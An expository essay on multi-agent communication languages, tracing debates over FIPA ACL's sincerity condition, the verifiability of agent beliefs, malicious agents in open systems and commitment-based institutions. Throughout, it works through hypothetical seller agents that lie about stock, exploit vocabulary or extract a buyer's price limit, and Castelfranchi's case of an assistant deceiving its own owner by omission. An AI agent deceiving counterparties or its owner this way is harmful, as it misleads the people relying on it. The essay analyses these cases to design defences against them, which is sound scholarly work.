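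FIPA recognised that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere. A footnote gives the example of protecting confidential information and places such cases outside the specification's scope. The example is mild, since an agent can protect a secret without lying, and FIPA elsewhere suggests that it send a refusal. The footnote does not mention agents that lie for profit.

### Why the designers wanted the rule

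Both languages draw on speech-act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed. According to *Social Aspects*, a short account of the theory's place in agent research, a speaker typically acts to produce a state of mind in a listener. The act can fail because the listener generally controls her own state of mind.

Treating messages as actions let a program plan them like its other actions. A robot that plans to open a door checks whether it is at the door and what opening it will achieve. FIPA's definitions similarly specify the conditions for sending a message and its intended effect. In FIPA's model, an agent that intends some result also intends to perform one of the acts that produce it, unless it has a reason not to. It must then believe that the act is feasible or intend to make it so.

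A seller's agent may want the buyer's agent to believe that an item is in stock when its own record shows none. Sending an "inform" would have the desired effect, but its first precondition fails because the seller's agent does not believe the item is in stock. An agent that follows the model must first come to believe it, perhaps by ordering another unit. It cannot plan a lie because the model defines no act for lying.

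The condition about the receiver has a similar purpose. FIPA relates such conditions to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of quantity and relation, which concern how much a speaker should say and how relevant it should be. Grice meant his maxims to describe cooperative conversation.

The underlying logic also came from research on cooperation. FIPA's version rests mainly on the work of David Sadek, whose theory of rational interaction France Télécom used in ARTIMIS, a system for dialogue between people and computers. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, which describes ARTIMIS, explains that its reasoning component could also work without the natural-language parts, as an ordinary agent in a multi-agent system. That is technically plausible, but a person who asks an information service a question usually has a cooperative partner, while a buyer's agent that asks a stranger for a price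 may not.

Some researchers made cooperation explicit. In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts* (1996), Smith and Cohen proposed that agents build, maintain and disband teams by communicating. In their account, even a request helps to form a joint intention, the shared state of mind thought to underlie teamwork.

Precise definitions also had a practical purpose. KQML had split into dialects, and its implementations generally could not work together. Defining messages by what senders believe and intend seemed to give each message a common meaning that did not depend on any one program's internal design.

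### One lie in a well-formed message

Suppose the seller's record shows no units of item 17, but the seller's agent sends the "inform" message above anyway, hoping to take payment. The buyer's agent can parse the message, is familiar with its notation and ontology, and receives it as a proper reply to its question. The seller's agent intends the buyer's agent to believe the statement and doesn't think the buyer's agent already has a view on it. Only the sincerity condition fails, and the buyer's agent cannot detect this because it cannot observe what the seller's agent believes.

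Compliance depends on what the seller's agent believed when it sent the message. An inspector could not determine this even by seeing every message and every shelf and waiting for the delivery, because an honest seller with an outdated record can send a false message and a liar can send one that happens to be true.

The condition also permits deception by a true statement, such as an accurate price that leaves out a compulsory fee.

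A buyer's agent that reasoned exactly as FIPA's formal model prescribes would be even worse off. In that model, every agent believes that whenever an act has taken place, its lasting preconditions hold. The buyer's agent sees that the seller's agent has sent an "inform", so it concludes that the seller's agent believes the item is in stock. It can still wonder whether the seller is mistaken, but it can't suspect a lie. FIPA's explanation in ordinary language, unlike the formal model, makes acceptance depend on trust in the sender's sincerity as well as its reliability.

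### Singh's objection to private meanings

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, presented his objections at a FIPA meeting in April 1997 and published a fuller version the following year. He objected mainly that the languages defined messages by private states of mind, as if agents could read each other's minds. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argued that this approach does not suit most multiagent applications, because different people build the agents and there is no uniform way to determine the agents' beliefs and intentions.

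Singh argued that a standard is useless if nobody can test compliance with it. When an exchange breaks down, people need to find out which agent failed to comply. He asked how anyone could establish that an agent believes it is raining. Looking for the word "raining" in a part of the program labelled "beliefs" would not work for most practical agents, because they have no such part. Two agents with identical lists of beliefs could also behave so differently that an observer would doubt they believed the same things.

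Without such a list, anyone can claim anything about what an agent believes. Whether the agent complies then depends only on what its designer says in the program's documentation. Singh remarked that a programmer could achieve compliance by inserting the comment "This program is correct". A dishonest seller could easily do the same.

Singh contrasted this with public conventions that make words binding. Someone who bids for an expensive item at Sotheby's is liable for the price even without having intended to pay, so the auctioneer doesn't need to know what the bidder was thinking. Under FIPA ACL's definition, a seller's agent that agrees to hold an item until six o'clock reports its intention to do so but takes on no obligation to the buyer.

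The definitions could also obstruct honest agents. Repeating agreed terms is a normal and useful part of doing business, so an agent may want to end a negotiation by saying, "Okay, so the price is $5." The condition about the receiver's existing views rules this message out, because the agent believes the receiver already agrees.

Singh accepted that Arcol's assumptions suited its original purpose, which was to let a program deal with its user. He thought them unsuitable for electronic commerce and any negotiation, where nobody can take sincerity for granted. Designers could use the language there only by subverting its official meanings. He also complained that Arcol required agents to help and believe each other. That criticism applies less well to the later FIPA text, which lets agents ignore requests and withhold belief but still requires the sender to be sincere.

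Two decades later, Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, linked the problem to the origins of the AI approach to communication. That approach based its models on human language and on tools for assisting people, so it assumed a cooperative setting in which the user wants help. Singh instead proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create.

### Wooldridge and the verification problem

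In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) made the complaint about testing precise by asking when an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to the meaning of its messages. Checking the form of a message is trivial, but to check its meaning, the observer has to treat the language's definition as a specification and show that the agent's program satisfies it.

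If "inform" requires the sender to believe what it states, an observer checking compliance must show that the program believes each statement it sends this way. Wooldridge (1999) pointed out in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* that computer scientists knew how to prove that a program meets many kinds of specification, but not how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to a program. Without a rule that connects the program's states to its beliefs, even an observer with the complete source code cannot prove that the program believes what it states.

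FIPA explains that an agent's goals and intentions can be explicit items in its data or implicit in the "programming assumptions" of a simple Java or database agent. This makes the standard easy to adopt, but it also means that two inspectors could read the same program and disagree about what the agent intends.

FIPA acknowledged that it had not found a way to show that an agent conforms to the formal model, and left this for further work.

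Wooldridge's proposed solution replaced belief with a technical notion of knowledge. A program's local state consists of the point it has reached in its instructions and the contents of its memory. The system's state combines the local states of all its programs. An agent cannot distinguish two system states if its own local state is the same in both. It knows a statement if the statement is true in every system state it cannot distinguish from the present one. This definition applies to any program, whether or not its designer gave it a list of beliefs.

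Suppose a seller's program stores the number of units in a variable and reaches the instruction to send "my record shows a unit" only when that number is above zero. The statement is then true whenever the program is about to send it, so the program counts as knowing it. An inspector can prove this from the instructions. If another path leads to the same instruction when the number is zero, the proof fails, and the inspector has found that the program can send the message without knowing it to be true.

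Wooldridge's replacement is stricter than FIPA's condition because it counts honest errors as violations. Suppose a seller's program reports that a unit is on the shelf, but a separate program may sell the last one before the seller's record changes. The seller's program cannot distinguish a stocked shelf from one that has just become empty, so it doesn't know that a unit is there. Its report therefore violates Wooldridge's condition, even if the program is honest and happens to be right.

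To run the test, the inspector also needs the seller's program and a model of the other programs in the system, because what an agent knows depends on which states are possible. A stranger is unlikely to grant that access. Wooldridge presented his language as a proof of concept, not as a serious proposal for a standard. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) later applied model checking, an automatic way to verify systems with a finite number of states, to agents written in a suitable programming language. This made verification more practical for developers who have the code, but it does not help a buyer's agent that has only the seller's reply.

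### Pitt and Mamdani on separating rules from guidance

Jeremy Pitt and Abe Mamdani agreed that states of mind could not fully define a message's meaning, but they did not want to discard them. *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language* (Pitt and Mamdani, 1999) proposed defining a language through protocols, which set out how messages may follow one another. Beliefs and intentions would then explain how an agent gets from what it thinks about a message to what it does in response. The protocol-based definition would be normative, meaning that every agent must comply with it, rather than informative, meaning that it only offers guidance.

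In the purchase, a normative protocol might require the seller's agent to answer a question about stock with an assertion, a refusal or a statement that it did not understand. Anyone who can see the messages can check whether it has done so. An informative section could describe how a well-designed agent consults its record and chooses an answer, without requiring participants to follow that procedure.

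Pitt and Mamdani (2000), in *Some Legal Aspects of Inter-agent Communication*, applied the distinction to sincerity. They argued that the sincerity condition is a useful guideline for cooperating agents but should not be part of a language's normative standard meaning. They also separated what an assertion means in isolation from what it means in a particular conversation or application. For example, "in stock at 40 euros" may be information when a price-comparison agent collects it, but part of an offer when a buyer is about to pay. They saw this separation as a way to approach the legal consequences of what agents tell each other.

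Their proposal removes the sincerity condition from the mandatory part of the standard, which brings that part closer to what the standard can enforce. But a protocol checks only the order of messages, not whether they are true. When the lying seller answers the buyer's question with "in stock", the reply is permitted and the lie no longer violates the mandatory part, so the buyer needs some other reason to believe it.

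### The case for keeping the sincerity condition

People break rules of language without showing that the rules are mistaken. The sincerity condition describes the correct use of "inform", and a liar depends on it, because a false "in stock" is profitable only if buyers take an assertion to express a belief. Without that condition, a buyer's agent could conclude nothing about the seller's beliefs from the message alone. This is a good reason to regard sincerity as part of the meaning of an assertion, but it doesn't meet the objection of Singh and Wooldridge, who wanted a technical standard that would also allow someone to identify the agent at fault.

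In a closed system, the sincerity condition is reasonable and useful. In a supermarket chain that has built all its own agents, for example, the stock agent might report to the ordering agent that 12 crates remain. The ordering agent can infer that the stock agent's record shows 12 and plan accordingly. If an employee finds only 3 crates, the developers know to look for a fault in the record or in the information that feeds it, provided they wrote the stock agent to report what it has recorded.

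Belief can also have a definite meaning in such a system. For Labrou and Finin, an agent believes a statement if the statement is true for that agent or the agent can prove it from its knowledge base. They described mental terms as only a way of viewing an agent and deliberately avoided tying KQML to one theory of how agents think. Developers who control the knowledge base can be confident about the agent's beliefs because they can inspect it, but a buyer has no such control over a stranger's agent.

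Most early uses of the languages probably did little to test the assumption that speakers are sincere. Labrou and colleagues describe KQML systems for planning and scheduling in factories, among other uses, and report that each implementation introduced its own supporting services. They say different implementations failed to work together mainly because individual research groups had nothing to gain from making them compatible. Agents that can't talk to outsiders have little opportunity to be deceived by them. As of spring 1998, no published work described a deployed system as using FIPA ACL.

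Labrou and colleagues also doubted that formal meanings had much influence on working programs. If an agent had no explicit beliefs or intentions, its programmer would probably follow an intuitive understanding of "tell" or "inform". They thought developers more urgently needed services for registering agents and finding others. They saw promise in scripted conversations, which focus on the messages an agent sends rather than its internal states, but they did not present them as a test of conformance.

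Other researchers tried to repair the belief-based approach. In *A Formal Framework for Agent Interaction Semantics*, Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings called FIPA's definitions informative but "complicated and contentious", and proposed a logic that combined beliefs and intentions with a formal treatment of actions and protocols. In *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language*, Vieira, Moreira, Wooldridge and colleagues (2007) still considered it extremely difficult to give languages of this kind a satisfactory formal meaning. FIPA left its definition of "inform" unchanged. The version it approved in December 2002 has the same sincerity condition that Labrou and colleagues described in 1999, and it still leaves conformance testing for the future.

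## The argument of 2000 that openness makes benevolence unrealistic

Singh and Wooldridge objected that nobody could check whether a sender met the sincerity condition. Paul Davidsson, then at the University of Karlskrona/Ronneby in Sweden, argued that there was no reason to expect every sender on the open Internet to meet it. He made this argument in *Emergent Societies of Information Agents*, an invited paper for a workshop in Boston in July 2000.

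An information agent finds, combines and passes on information for its owner. Klusch and Kerschberg (2000), in the workshop proceedings *Cooperative Information Agents IV*, recall that research on such agents began with the problem of accessing many sources that store information in different ways. These sources are awkward to use but not hostile. By 2000 the field had also taken up negotiation and communities of agents, where other agents may have their own interests.

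### Premises and conclusion

Davidsson's argument started from a forecast that the Internet would soon link billions of entities, from personal devices to old databases, and that software agents would control more and more of them. Millions of information agents would then be able to communicate with one another, and many would hold a lot of information about their owners.

1. Anyone may add an agent to the Internet.
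2. The agents on it therefore serve different owners, whose goals may conflict.
3. As more money moves over the Internet, more malicious agents will appear.
4. Nobody can therefore assume that an unknown agent is benevolent.
5. Yet "most of this research assumes that agents are benevolent".
6. Research on agents for the Internet must therefore take account of agents that are not benevolent, including malicious ones.

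Conflicting goals are enough to undermine the benevolent agent assumption, even without thieves online. The premise about money adds the claim that some agents will be malicious as well as self-interested. Davidsson predicted this from the growth of electronic commerce, not from a count of attacks.

Nobody designs the Internet's agents as a whole from the top down, so Davidsson asked what it would take for stable and trustworthy societies to emerge among agents from many sources. He concluded that researchers needed to study this question taking malicious agents into account.

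Assuming benevolence can mean expecting other agents to be benevolent or building a benevolent agent oneself. Both are risky among strangers. Suppose the buyer's agent knows that its owner would pay up to 50 euros for an item. If it believes everything the seller's agent states, it may pay for something that does not exist. It will reveal the 50-euro limit, and probably pay that much, if it answers every question the seller's agent asks. This second risk is as serious as the first because, as Davidsson points out, agents hold information about their owners.

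### One purchase at four levels

Davidsson divided communication between agents into four levels: syntax, semantics, conversation and social behaviour. He argued in detail only about semantics, but held that similar objections applied to the other three levels.

Syntax concerns the form of a message. According to *Communication between Agents*, an online introduction to the subject, an agent at this level must be able to divide a message into parts such as the sender, the language and the content. A malicious seller's agent can write a syntactically correct message with the name of a well-known shop in the sender field. It can also send a deliberately faulty message to try to crash the buyer's program.

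At the semantic level, both agents must understand the symbols in the same way, which usually requires a shared ontology. Davidsson's argument is most specific at this level, because KQML and FIPA ACL have a sincerity condition. The seller's agent can lie about its stock, but it can also exploit the vocabulary, for example by using "in stock" for goods it could get from a wholesaler in three weeks. A self-interested agent may take the order before clearing up the misunderstanding, whereas a benevolent one would clear it up as soon as it noticed.

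Conversation rules determine which message may follow which. If they allow the seller's agent to answer a question with a question, it can ask how many units the buyer wants, how soon, and at what maximum price, then end the conversation once it has learned enough to set its prices. This breaks no rule about the order of messages. The agent could also offer to hold the item until six o'clock, so that the buyer's agent stops looking elsewhere, and then withdraw the offer at five to six.

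The social level covers norms, such as sellers delivering what buyers have paid for, and the choice of whom to deal with. A buyer's agent could ask a third agent which sellers observe this norm, but the third agent may be earning a commission from the seller it recommends. Davidsson found that researchers were most aware of the problem at this level, which is unsurprising, since agents that always help each other have little use for norms or reputations. The same workshop volume includes a paper by Bin Yu and Munindar Singh on managing reputation in electronic communities.

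The argument extends unevenly from semantics to the other levels. A message format does not depend on good will, since a parser handles false messages as well as true ones. At the syntactic level, the buyer's agent lacks proof of who sent the message, which a digital signature can supply without changing the format. The objection to "inform" is more serious, because a signature can show who made a statement but not whether it is true.

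### Admission, police agents and responsible owners

Davidsson suggested that institutions could control which agents enter a society, that "police agents" could watch over the members, and that owners should answer for what their agents do.

In the purchase example, an institution might admit a seller's agent only after its owner has registered a name and address. A police agent might then pose as a buyer, order the item and see whether it arrives. If it does not, buyers who paid can claim their money back from the registered owner. These measures do not depend on the seller's agent being benevolent, but they need someone to run the register and someone with the power to exclude a seller.

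Police agents can detect only behavior that is visible from outside. A test purchase exposes a seller that never delivers, but not one that has 200 units and tells every buyer that only one is left. To catch that lie, the police agent would have to see the warehouse or compare what the seller tells many buyers. A police agent also has an owner, whom the other members need some reason to trust.

The two remaining remedies, policing and owner responsibility, depend on each other. In a fully open society, a buyer who wants to hold an agent's owner responsible must first find that owner. A police agent has no one to report to who could shut the offender out, and the offender's owner can easily start another agent under a new name. Both remedies therefore work best where an institution already controls entry, which means the society is no longer fully open.

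Davidsson made this drawback of openness explicit in 2001, when he compared types of artificial society. Open societies support openness and flexibility (roughly, agents' freedom to behave as their designers like). Closed societies support stability (the results of an action are predictable) and trustfulness (owners have grounds to trust the society). Many applications need some of each, so he proposed semi-open and semi-closed societies as better compromises.

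The two compromises protect buyers differently. Sellers run their own programs in a semi-open marketplace but use the operator's in a semi-closed one. If the operator's standard selling agent always reports the stock record, a seller cannot program it to claim falsely that only one unit is left. But the seller can still enter false figures in the record, and every agent's owner has to trust the operator. A buyer who gives the platform a maximum price, for example, reveals it to a firm that may earn more when prices are higher.

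Researchers still propose putting a trusted party in the middle. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue that mediators should guide the design of today's agents, because agents that each serve their own stakeholders can produce results that are bad for everyone.

### Deception for good reasons

Even if an institution kept out every malicious agent, some of the remaining agents would still deceive. Cristiano Castelfranchi predicted that some agents would deceive to commit fraud or theft, and others for good reasons or even in the interest of the person deceived. His paper, *Artificial Liars: Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2000, the same year as Davidsson's.

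Castelfranchi's first example is confidential data. Database researchers had already developed "multi-level security", in which a system gives an unauthorised user a deliberately wrong answer or a cover story, because a refusal can itself reveal something. Suppose a supplier's agent asks a firm's agent whether the firm is negotiating with a rival supplier. If the firm's agent normally answers "no" when there are no talks, "I cannot say" amounts to "yes". FIPA recommended a refusal in such cases, but this protects the secret only if the agent also refuses when it has nothing to hide.

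That exception weakens the word "necessarily" in Castelfranchi's title. A firm can instruct its agent to refuse every question about negotiations, whether or not any are under way. The agent then protects the secret without lying, but it also can't tell anyone when there are no negotiations. Some designers will have their agents lie rather than answer fewer questions.

The example of bidding is less convincing. Castelfranchi observes that a buyer does not want its agent to bid the full value of an item if a lower bid might win, and concludes that ordinary bargaining has to be deceptive. But an agent that offers 30 euros is not claiming that 30 is the most its owner would pay, so the low bid is not a lie. It becomes deceptive if the agent adds that its owner cannot afford more, or otherwise tries to make the seller believe this. The incentive to bid low also depends on the rules, and an honest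 bid is best when the winner's payment depends on the next-best bid, as in Rosenschein and Zlotkin's telephone auction.

His third case concerns an agent that deceives its own owner. A doctor may say little about a drug's side effects to avoid discouraging the patient, and a message recommending a contraceptive may not stress that it can fail. Castelfranchi expected software assistants to give much of this advice and asked whether they would be paternalistic in the same way. If an assistant kept quiet so that its owner would think the drug had no side effects, it would be deceiving by omission, even if the owner ended up healthier.

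Davidsson objected that benevolence was unrealistic, but Castelfranchi also thought it undesirable. He had written in 1995 that agents which are benevolent by nature towards everyone are neither autonomous nor rational. He wanted agents to take on another's goal only when they gained from it, as people feed chickens in order to eat better themselves.

If only malicious agents lied, a police agent could treat any false statement as evidence of malice. But a bank's agent might give false answers to protect its customers' accounts, and a police agent that treated every falsehood as an offence would punish the bank. The society's rules must therefore specify which deceptions are forbidden.

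### How much research assumed benevolence

Davidsson supported the claim about "most of this research" with examples, mainly the two standard languages. They are good examples because their designers meant them to connect programs by different builders. But two standards are not enough to establish what most researchers assumed, and a survey of papers would have been better evidence.

The workshop volume is a small sample of about two dozen papers, six of which form a section on rational agents for electronic commerce. Jeffrey Kephart of IBM wrote about economic incentives for information agents. Felix Brandt, Wilfried Brauer and Gerhard Weiss assigned tasks through auctions that reward honest bids. Chhaya Mudgal and Julita Vassileva modelled the opponent in a negotiation with incomplete information. Such work would have little point if agents shared all their goals. The programme committee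 included Rosenschein, who had criticised the benevolent agent assumption 15 years earlier, along with Castelfranchi and Davidsson.

Mohamed and Huhns also quote a 1997 paper in which d'Inverno, Luck and Wooldridge, some of the field's best-known researchers, call the assumption of benevolence reasonable for many distributed problem-solving systems but inappropriate in most multiagent settings.

Farkas and Huhns (2002) observed that work on agent technologies had focused on "interoperability, distributed problem solving, and cooperation". They warned that malicious users and their agents could disclose or sabotage other people's sensitive information. This supports Davidsson's (2000) general impression, though it is another expert judgement rather than a count.

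Whether Davidsson's "most" is right depends on what "benevolent" means. If it means having compatible goals, a substantial part of the research in 2000 had already dropped the assumption. Negotiation researchers no longer assumed that agents shared goals, and many no longer assumed that agents were sincere. But the agents in their models usually still followed the rules of the encounter. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's postmen lie about their letters but deliver every letter they have agreed to take, whereas a thief would take the payment and deliver nothing. If "benevolent" means keeping to the rules, Davidsson's "most" is much easier to accept. His call for work on malicious agents was justified on either reading.

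Most multi-agent systems of the time were closed, so research that assumed benevolence may have described its own systems correctly. The criticism applies to work offered for use among strangers, including the standard languages.

### What follows when nobody can guarantee benevolence

People buy from strangers without a guarantee that they are honest, and an agent can reasonably do the same. Suppose the item is worth 50 euros to the buyer's owner, costs 40, and the seller wants the money in advance. An honest sale leaves the owner 10 euros better off and a fraudulent one leaves the owner 40 worse off. If a share p of sellers is honest, the expected gain is

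10p − 40(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 0.8. If 95 sellers in 100 are honest, the buyer gains 7.50 euros on average by trusting a seller picked at random.

The calculation also shows how an institution helps. If an intermediary holds the payment until the item arrives, a failed purchase costs the buyer only 2 euros' worth of time. The expected gain is then 10p − 2(1 − p), so buying is worthwhile if more than one seller in six is honest. Because the buyer's agent has less to lose, it can rely on a much weaker assumption about sellers.

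This reasoning goes wrong if the designer treats p as fixed. If every buyer's agent pays in advance, theft is very profitable, so dishonest owners will send more agents to the market. Trust that was reasonable when 95 sellers in 100 were honest can attract enough thieves to push that number below 80. This follows from Davidsson's premise about money. A designer who relies on today's honest majority should therefore also consider whether it would last if everyone relied on it.

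Some harms also depend on the worst agent rather than the average one. If 99 in 100 sellers are honest, a single purchase is a good bet, but an agent that sends its owner's card number to 1,000 sellers to collect quotes will on average give it to ten thieves. A small malicious minority is therefore enough to make benevolence an unsafe assumption when an agent shares secrets.

Without a guarantee of benevolence, an agent can still take a middle course between trusting every stranger and treating every stranger as an enemy (Sen 2002). Typical environments offer many situations in which helping takes the helper less work than it saves the other agent. If a favour takes 2 units of work and saves the other agent 5, two agents that do each other one such favour each gain 3. In Sen's earlier experiments, from 1996, agents helped those that had helped them before or might do so in future, and in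 the long run they did better than purely selfish agents. The scheme requires an agent to recognise its partners when it meets them again, which is hard where anyone can return under a new name.

Davidsson's argument also does not apply to closed systems, because its first premise is false for them. Assuming benevolence becomes dangerous when a firm later connects its own ordering agent to outside suppliers, since a program written to accept messages from trusted colleagues will then accept them from strangers. Researchers can still assume that all agents are honest when studying how they combine their findings, provided that whoever puts the method on the Internet adds protection against dishonest agents.

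### Benevolence as a norm on a simulated road

Mohamed and Huhns defended benevolence more directly by trying to show that a society gains from it. They had presented a simulator in a 1998 technical report, *Benevolent Agents*, so their work was not a reply to Davidsson. The simulator tests the decision to build helpful agents, and its agents need not believe what others tell them.

The later version, called Mattress In the Road, simulates cars on a road 32 units long. In the standard setting, a new car enters about once every four clock cycles unless another blocks the start, and cars sometimes drop mattresses by accident. A non-benevolent car takes 5 cycles to steer around a mattress, while a benevolent car takes 10 to stop and remove it. Each car has a random time limit of between 32 and 96 cycles to travel the whole road. Once a benevolent car has no time to spare, it stops removing mattresses.

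Leaving aside queues, a mattress left on the road delays the car that finds it, and each later car, by 5 cycles. Removing it takes 10 cycles once, so removal breaks even if only one more car would have met the mattress. If four more would have met it, removal saves 15 cycles overall.

Mohamed and Huhns ran simulations of 2,000 cycles, varied one factor at a time and measured the average time cars took to complete the road.

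| Factor varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Traffic, from 0 to 100% chance that a car enters | Benevolent cars are faster throughout, but the advantage is small above 80% |
| Mattresses, from 0 to 100% chance that one appears | Benevolent cars are faster up to 40%, with no significant difference above that |
| Share of benevolent cars, from 0 to 100% | Times improve sharply once the share passes 20% and hardly change above 50% |

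On a crowded road, cars wait for each other even when the mattresses have been cleared. When mattresses are very common, a new one soon replaces each one removed, so removing one helps few other cars. The benevolent cars also run out of spare time. Mohamed and Huhns concluded that only about half of a society's members need to be benevolent.

That result is encouraging for an open society because it suggests that benevolence can be useful without being universal, but it is preliminary. Random entries and mattresses made some of the curves uneven, and Mohamed and Huhns were still working on a statistical analysis of how the factors interact. The thresholds of 20% and 50% come from one road with one set of costs.

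The averages also obscure which cars lose time. In a mixed population, a benevolent car spends 5 extra cycles on every mattress it removes, while a non-benevolent car uses the cleared road and spends none. An owner who cares only about arriving early would therefore choose a non-benevolent car, whatever the others do. The finding that half is enough makes this problem worse, because above that share another benevolent car adds almost no benefit. Mohamed and Huhns suggest that kind acts may encourage others to act kindly, but the cars in their simulation cannot change type, so it does not test whether the norm would survive among owners free to abandon it.

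No car lies or drops a mattress on purpose, but the runs with more mattresses give a rough idea of what sabotage might do. If malicious cars littered the road until the chance of a mattress passed 40%, the benevolent cars would lose their advantage even though they were still working to clear it. This is an inference from accidental obstacles, and a deliberate attacker could do more damage by choosing where to drop the mattresses.

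Mohamed and Huhns had in mind applications where helping takes little effort and everyone benefits, not competition for money or power. For example, an agent might remove locks that failed programs have left on shared data, or close connections that nobody is using. Query agents might put their search results in a common database so that others don't have to repeat the search.

Even these favours require the helper or the receiver to believe information that could be false. An agent that removes abandoned locks can do harm if a malicious agent convinces it that a working program has failed. A false result in the common database would reach every agent that consults it, and those agents would be using the database to avoid checking the original sources.

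## Public commitments and rule-enforcing institutions, 2000–2013

The first family of replacements for the sincerity condition, the social approach, follows Singh's proposal to define a message by the commitment it creates. A commitment is one agent's public obligation to another, which outsiders can check.

### The life of a commitment

A commitment has four parts: a debtor, a creditor, a condition that triggers the debt, and what the debtor then owes the creditor. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* writes this as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). If a market treats "in stock, 40 euros" as an offer, the seller's agent creates a commitment such as this one by sending it:

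C(seller, buyer, buyer pays 40 euros by Monday noon, seller delivers the item by Friday)

Once the buyer pays on time, the seller is unconditionally committed to providing the item. The seller fulfils this commitment by delivering the item by Friday and breaks it by missing the deadline. If the buyer never pays and the seller never delivers, the commitment expires, as Chopra and Singh (2012) explain in *Agent Communication*. The buyer can also release the seller from the commitment.

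Researchers disagreed about who may cancel a commitment. The textbook allows the debtor to cancel. Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, allow only the creditor to do so. Under their rule, a seller's agent that promises to hold an item until six o'clock is still bound if it withdraws at five to six. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, lets the group in which the agents deal forbid cancellation, allow it at will or attach conditions, because agents sometimes cannot or will not keep a commitment, but free cancellation would defeat its purpose. A market could, for example, let sellers withdraw an offer until the buyer has paid.

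Fornara and Colombetti also attach a period to each commitment and distinguish statements that must be true throughout the period from those that must come true at some point within it. A seller that commits to "The item stays reserved until six" breaks the commitment as soon as it sells the item to someone else during that time. If it commits to "The item arrives by Friday", the commitment is broken only once Friday ends without the item having arrived.

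One agent cannot normally commit another to an action, so a request creates what Fornara and Colombetti call a precommitment, which binds the receiver only if it accepts. The receiver can also reject the precommitment, carry out the request immediately, or let the precommitment lapse by not responding in time. Under FIPA ACL, by contrast, agreeing to a request did not create an obligation.

### What an observer can check

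In the textbook's purchase protocol, the merchant commits to deliver if the customer pays, and the customer commits to pay if the merchant delivers, so each can wait for the other without breaking a commitment. Fornara and Colombetti avoid this with a form of proposal that specifies who must act first. Suppose the buyer's agent proposes to pay 40 euros by Monday noon in return for delivery by Friday. If the seller's agent accepts, the buyer owes the payment unconditionally, and the seller owes the item once the buyer has paid.

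| What happens | Buyer's commitment to pay | Seller's commitment to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Seller rejects the proposal | Lapses | Never takes effect |
| Seller accepts, buyer does not pay by Monday noon | Broken | Lapses |
| Seller accepts, buyer pays, item arrives by Friday | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| Seller accepts, buyer pays, item does not arrive by Friday | Fulfilled | Broken |

An observer with the messages and reliable records of payment and delivery can tell which row applies and who is at fault, without knowing what either agent believed. A liar with an empty warehouse and an honest seller with an outdated stock record break the same commitment if they take the money and deliver nothing. A seller that had no stock but quickly bought a unit elsewhere and delivered it has kept its commitment. In the textbook's example, a shipment fails to arrive on Wednesday, and it would be little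 consolation to the customer that the merchant had sincerely expected it to. The merchant's sincerity hardly matters to whether the customer is owed a refund. It matters more to a buyer deciding whether to deal with the same seller again, but the commitment alone does not help the buyer decide.

The approach also detects some deception that uses only true statements. For example, a seller may accurately quote a price of 40 euros but leave out a compulsory fee. If it then withholds the item from a buyer who has paid the 40 euros, it breaks its commitment.

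This works only if "40 euros" was an offer. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), Singh points out that a price quote may be a report of the last trade on a stock market, a firm offer in a shop, or a mixture of both in an auction. Singh concludes that researchers should stop looking for one set of message types with the same meaning everywhere, and that each community should define its own. A buyer's agent new to a market would then have to learn which messages commit sellers there before relying on them.

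Commitments also give agents more freedom than protocols that fix the order of messages. If such a protocol requires the merchant to ship before the customer pays, a customer who pays early violates it, even though the merchant has no reason to complain. An observer who checks commitments instead would find no violation.

The scheme suits plain statements of fact less well. Fornara and Colombetti define "inform" as a commitment to the truth of what the sender states, which makes it formally identical to a promise. Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* separates the two. An agent that states "only one unit is left" takes a position on a supposed fact, which Singh calls a dialectical commitment. An agent that promises to sell the unit for 40 euros takes on a practical commitment to bring something about. The buyer will find out whether the seller keeps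 the promise, but may never learn whether only one unit was left.

### Institutions and the power to act

Identifying the agent at fault does not get the buyer's money back. The textbook therefore places commitments within a social or legal context that often settles disputes and imposes penalties. For example, eBay may suspend the account of a winning bidder who does not pay.

Marc Esteva, Juan Rodríguez-Aguilar, Carles Sierra and others designed whole marketplaces, called electronic institutions, on this principle. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt explain in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* that the designers of an electronic institution define its roles, the exchanges agents may have, the "scenes" in which smaller groups meet for particular purposes, and the rules that set out members' obligations. An auction house might have one scene for registration and another for bidding.

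*Animated Specifications of Computational Societies* (Artikis, Pitt and Sergot, 2002) gave a formal model of open computational societies. In this model, a society is open if its members' behavior cannot be predicted, their internal design is not public, and they need not share goals. Most of these societies would be semi-open by Davidsson and Johansson's classification, because agents usually have to obtain a role before they enter. For example, a trusted third party might announce the role of auctioneer and its requirements, invite applications, and appoint a qualified applicant if the auction has no auctioneer yet. Applicants can prove their qualifications with certificates, so the authority does not have to inspect their programs.

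The model distinguishes between being able, permitted and empowered to do something. An agent is empowered if the institution's rules give its act an official effect. Anyone can bang a table with a mallet, but this closes a meeting only if that person has the power to close it. Artikis and colleagues call an act valid at time t if and only if the agent performs it at t and has the power to perform it at t. In an auction, an agent can have some of ability, permission and power without the others.

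| Bidder's situation | Able | Empowered | Permitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its connection has failed | No | Yes | Yes | It makes no bid |
| It bids before the auctioneer has announced the item | Yes | No | Depends on the rules | The bid does not count |
| It bids without enough money, which the rules forbid | Yes | Yes | No | The bid counts, but the bidder has broken a rule |
| It bids at the right time and has enough money | Yes | Yes | Yes | The bid counts |

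In the third case, a bid that counts can win and leave the seller with a buyer who cannot pay. The auction house could block such bids or declare them void, a strategy called regimentation, but it would then have to know every bidder's funds at the time of each bid. Artikis and colleagues consider the opportunities for effective regimentation very limited, which is why institutions also need penalties.

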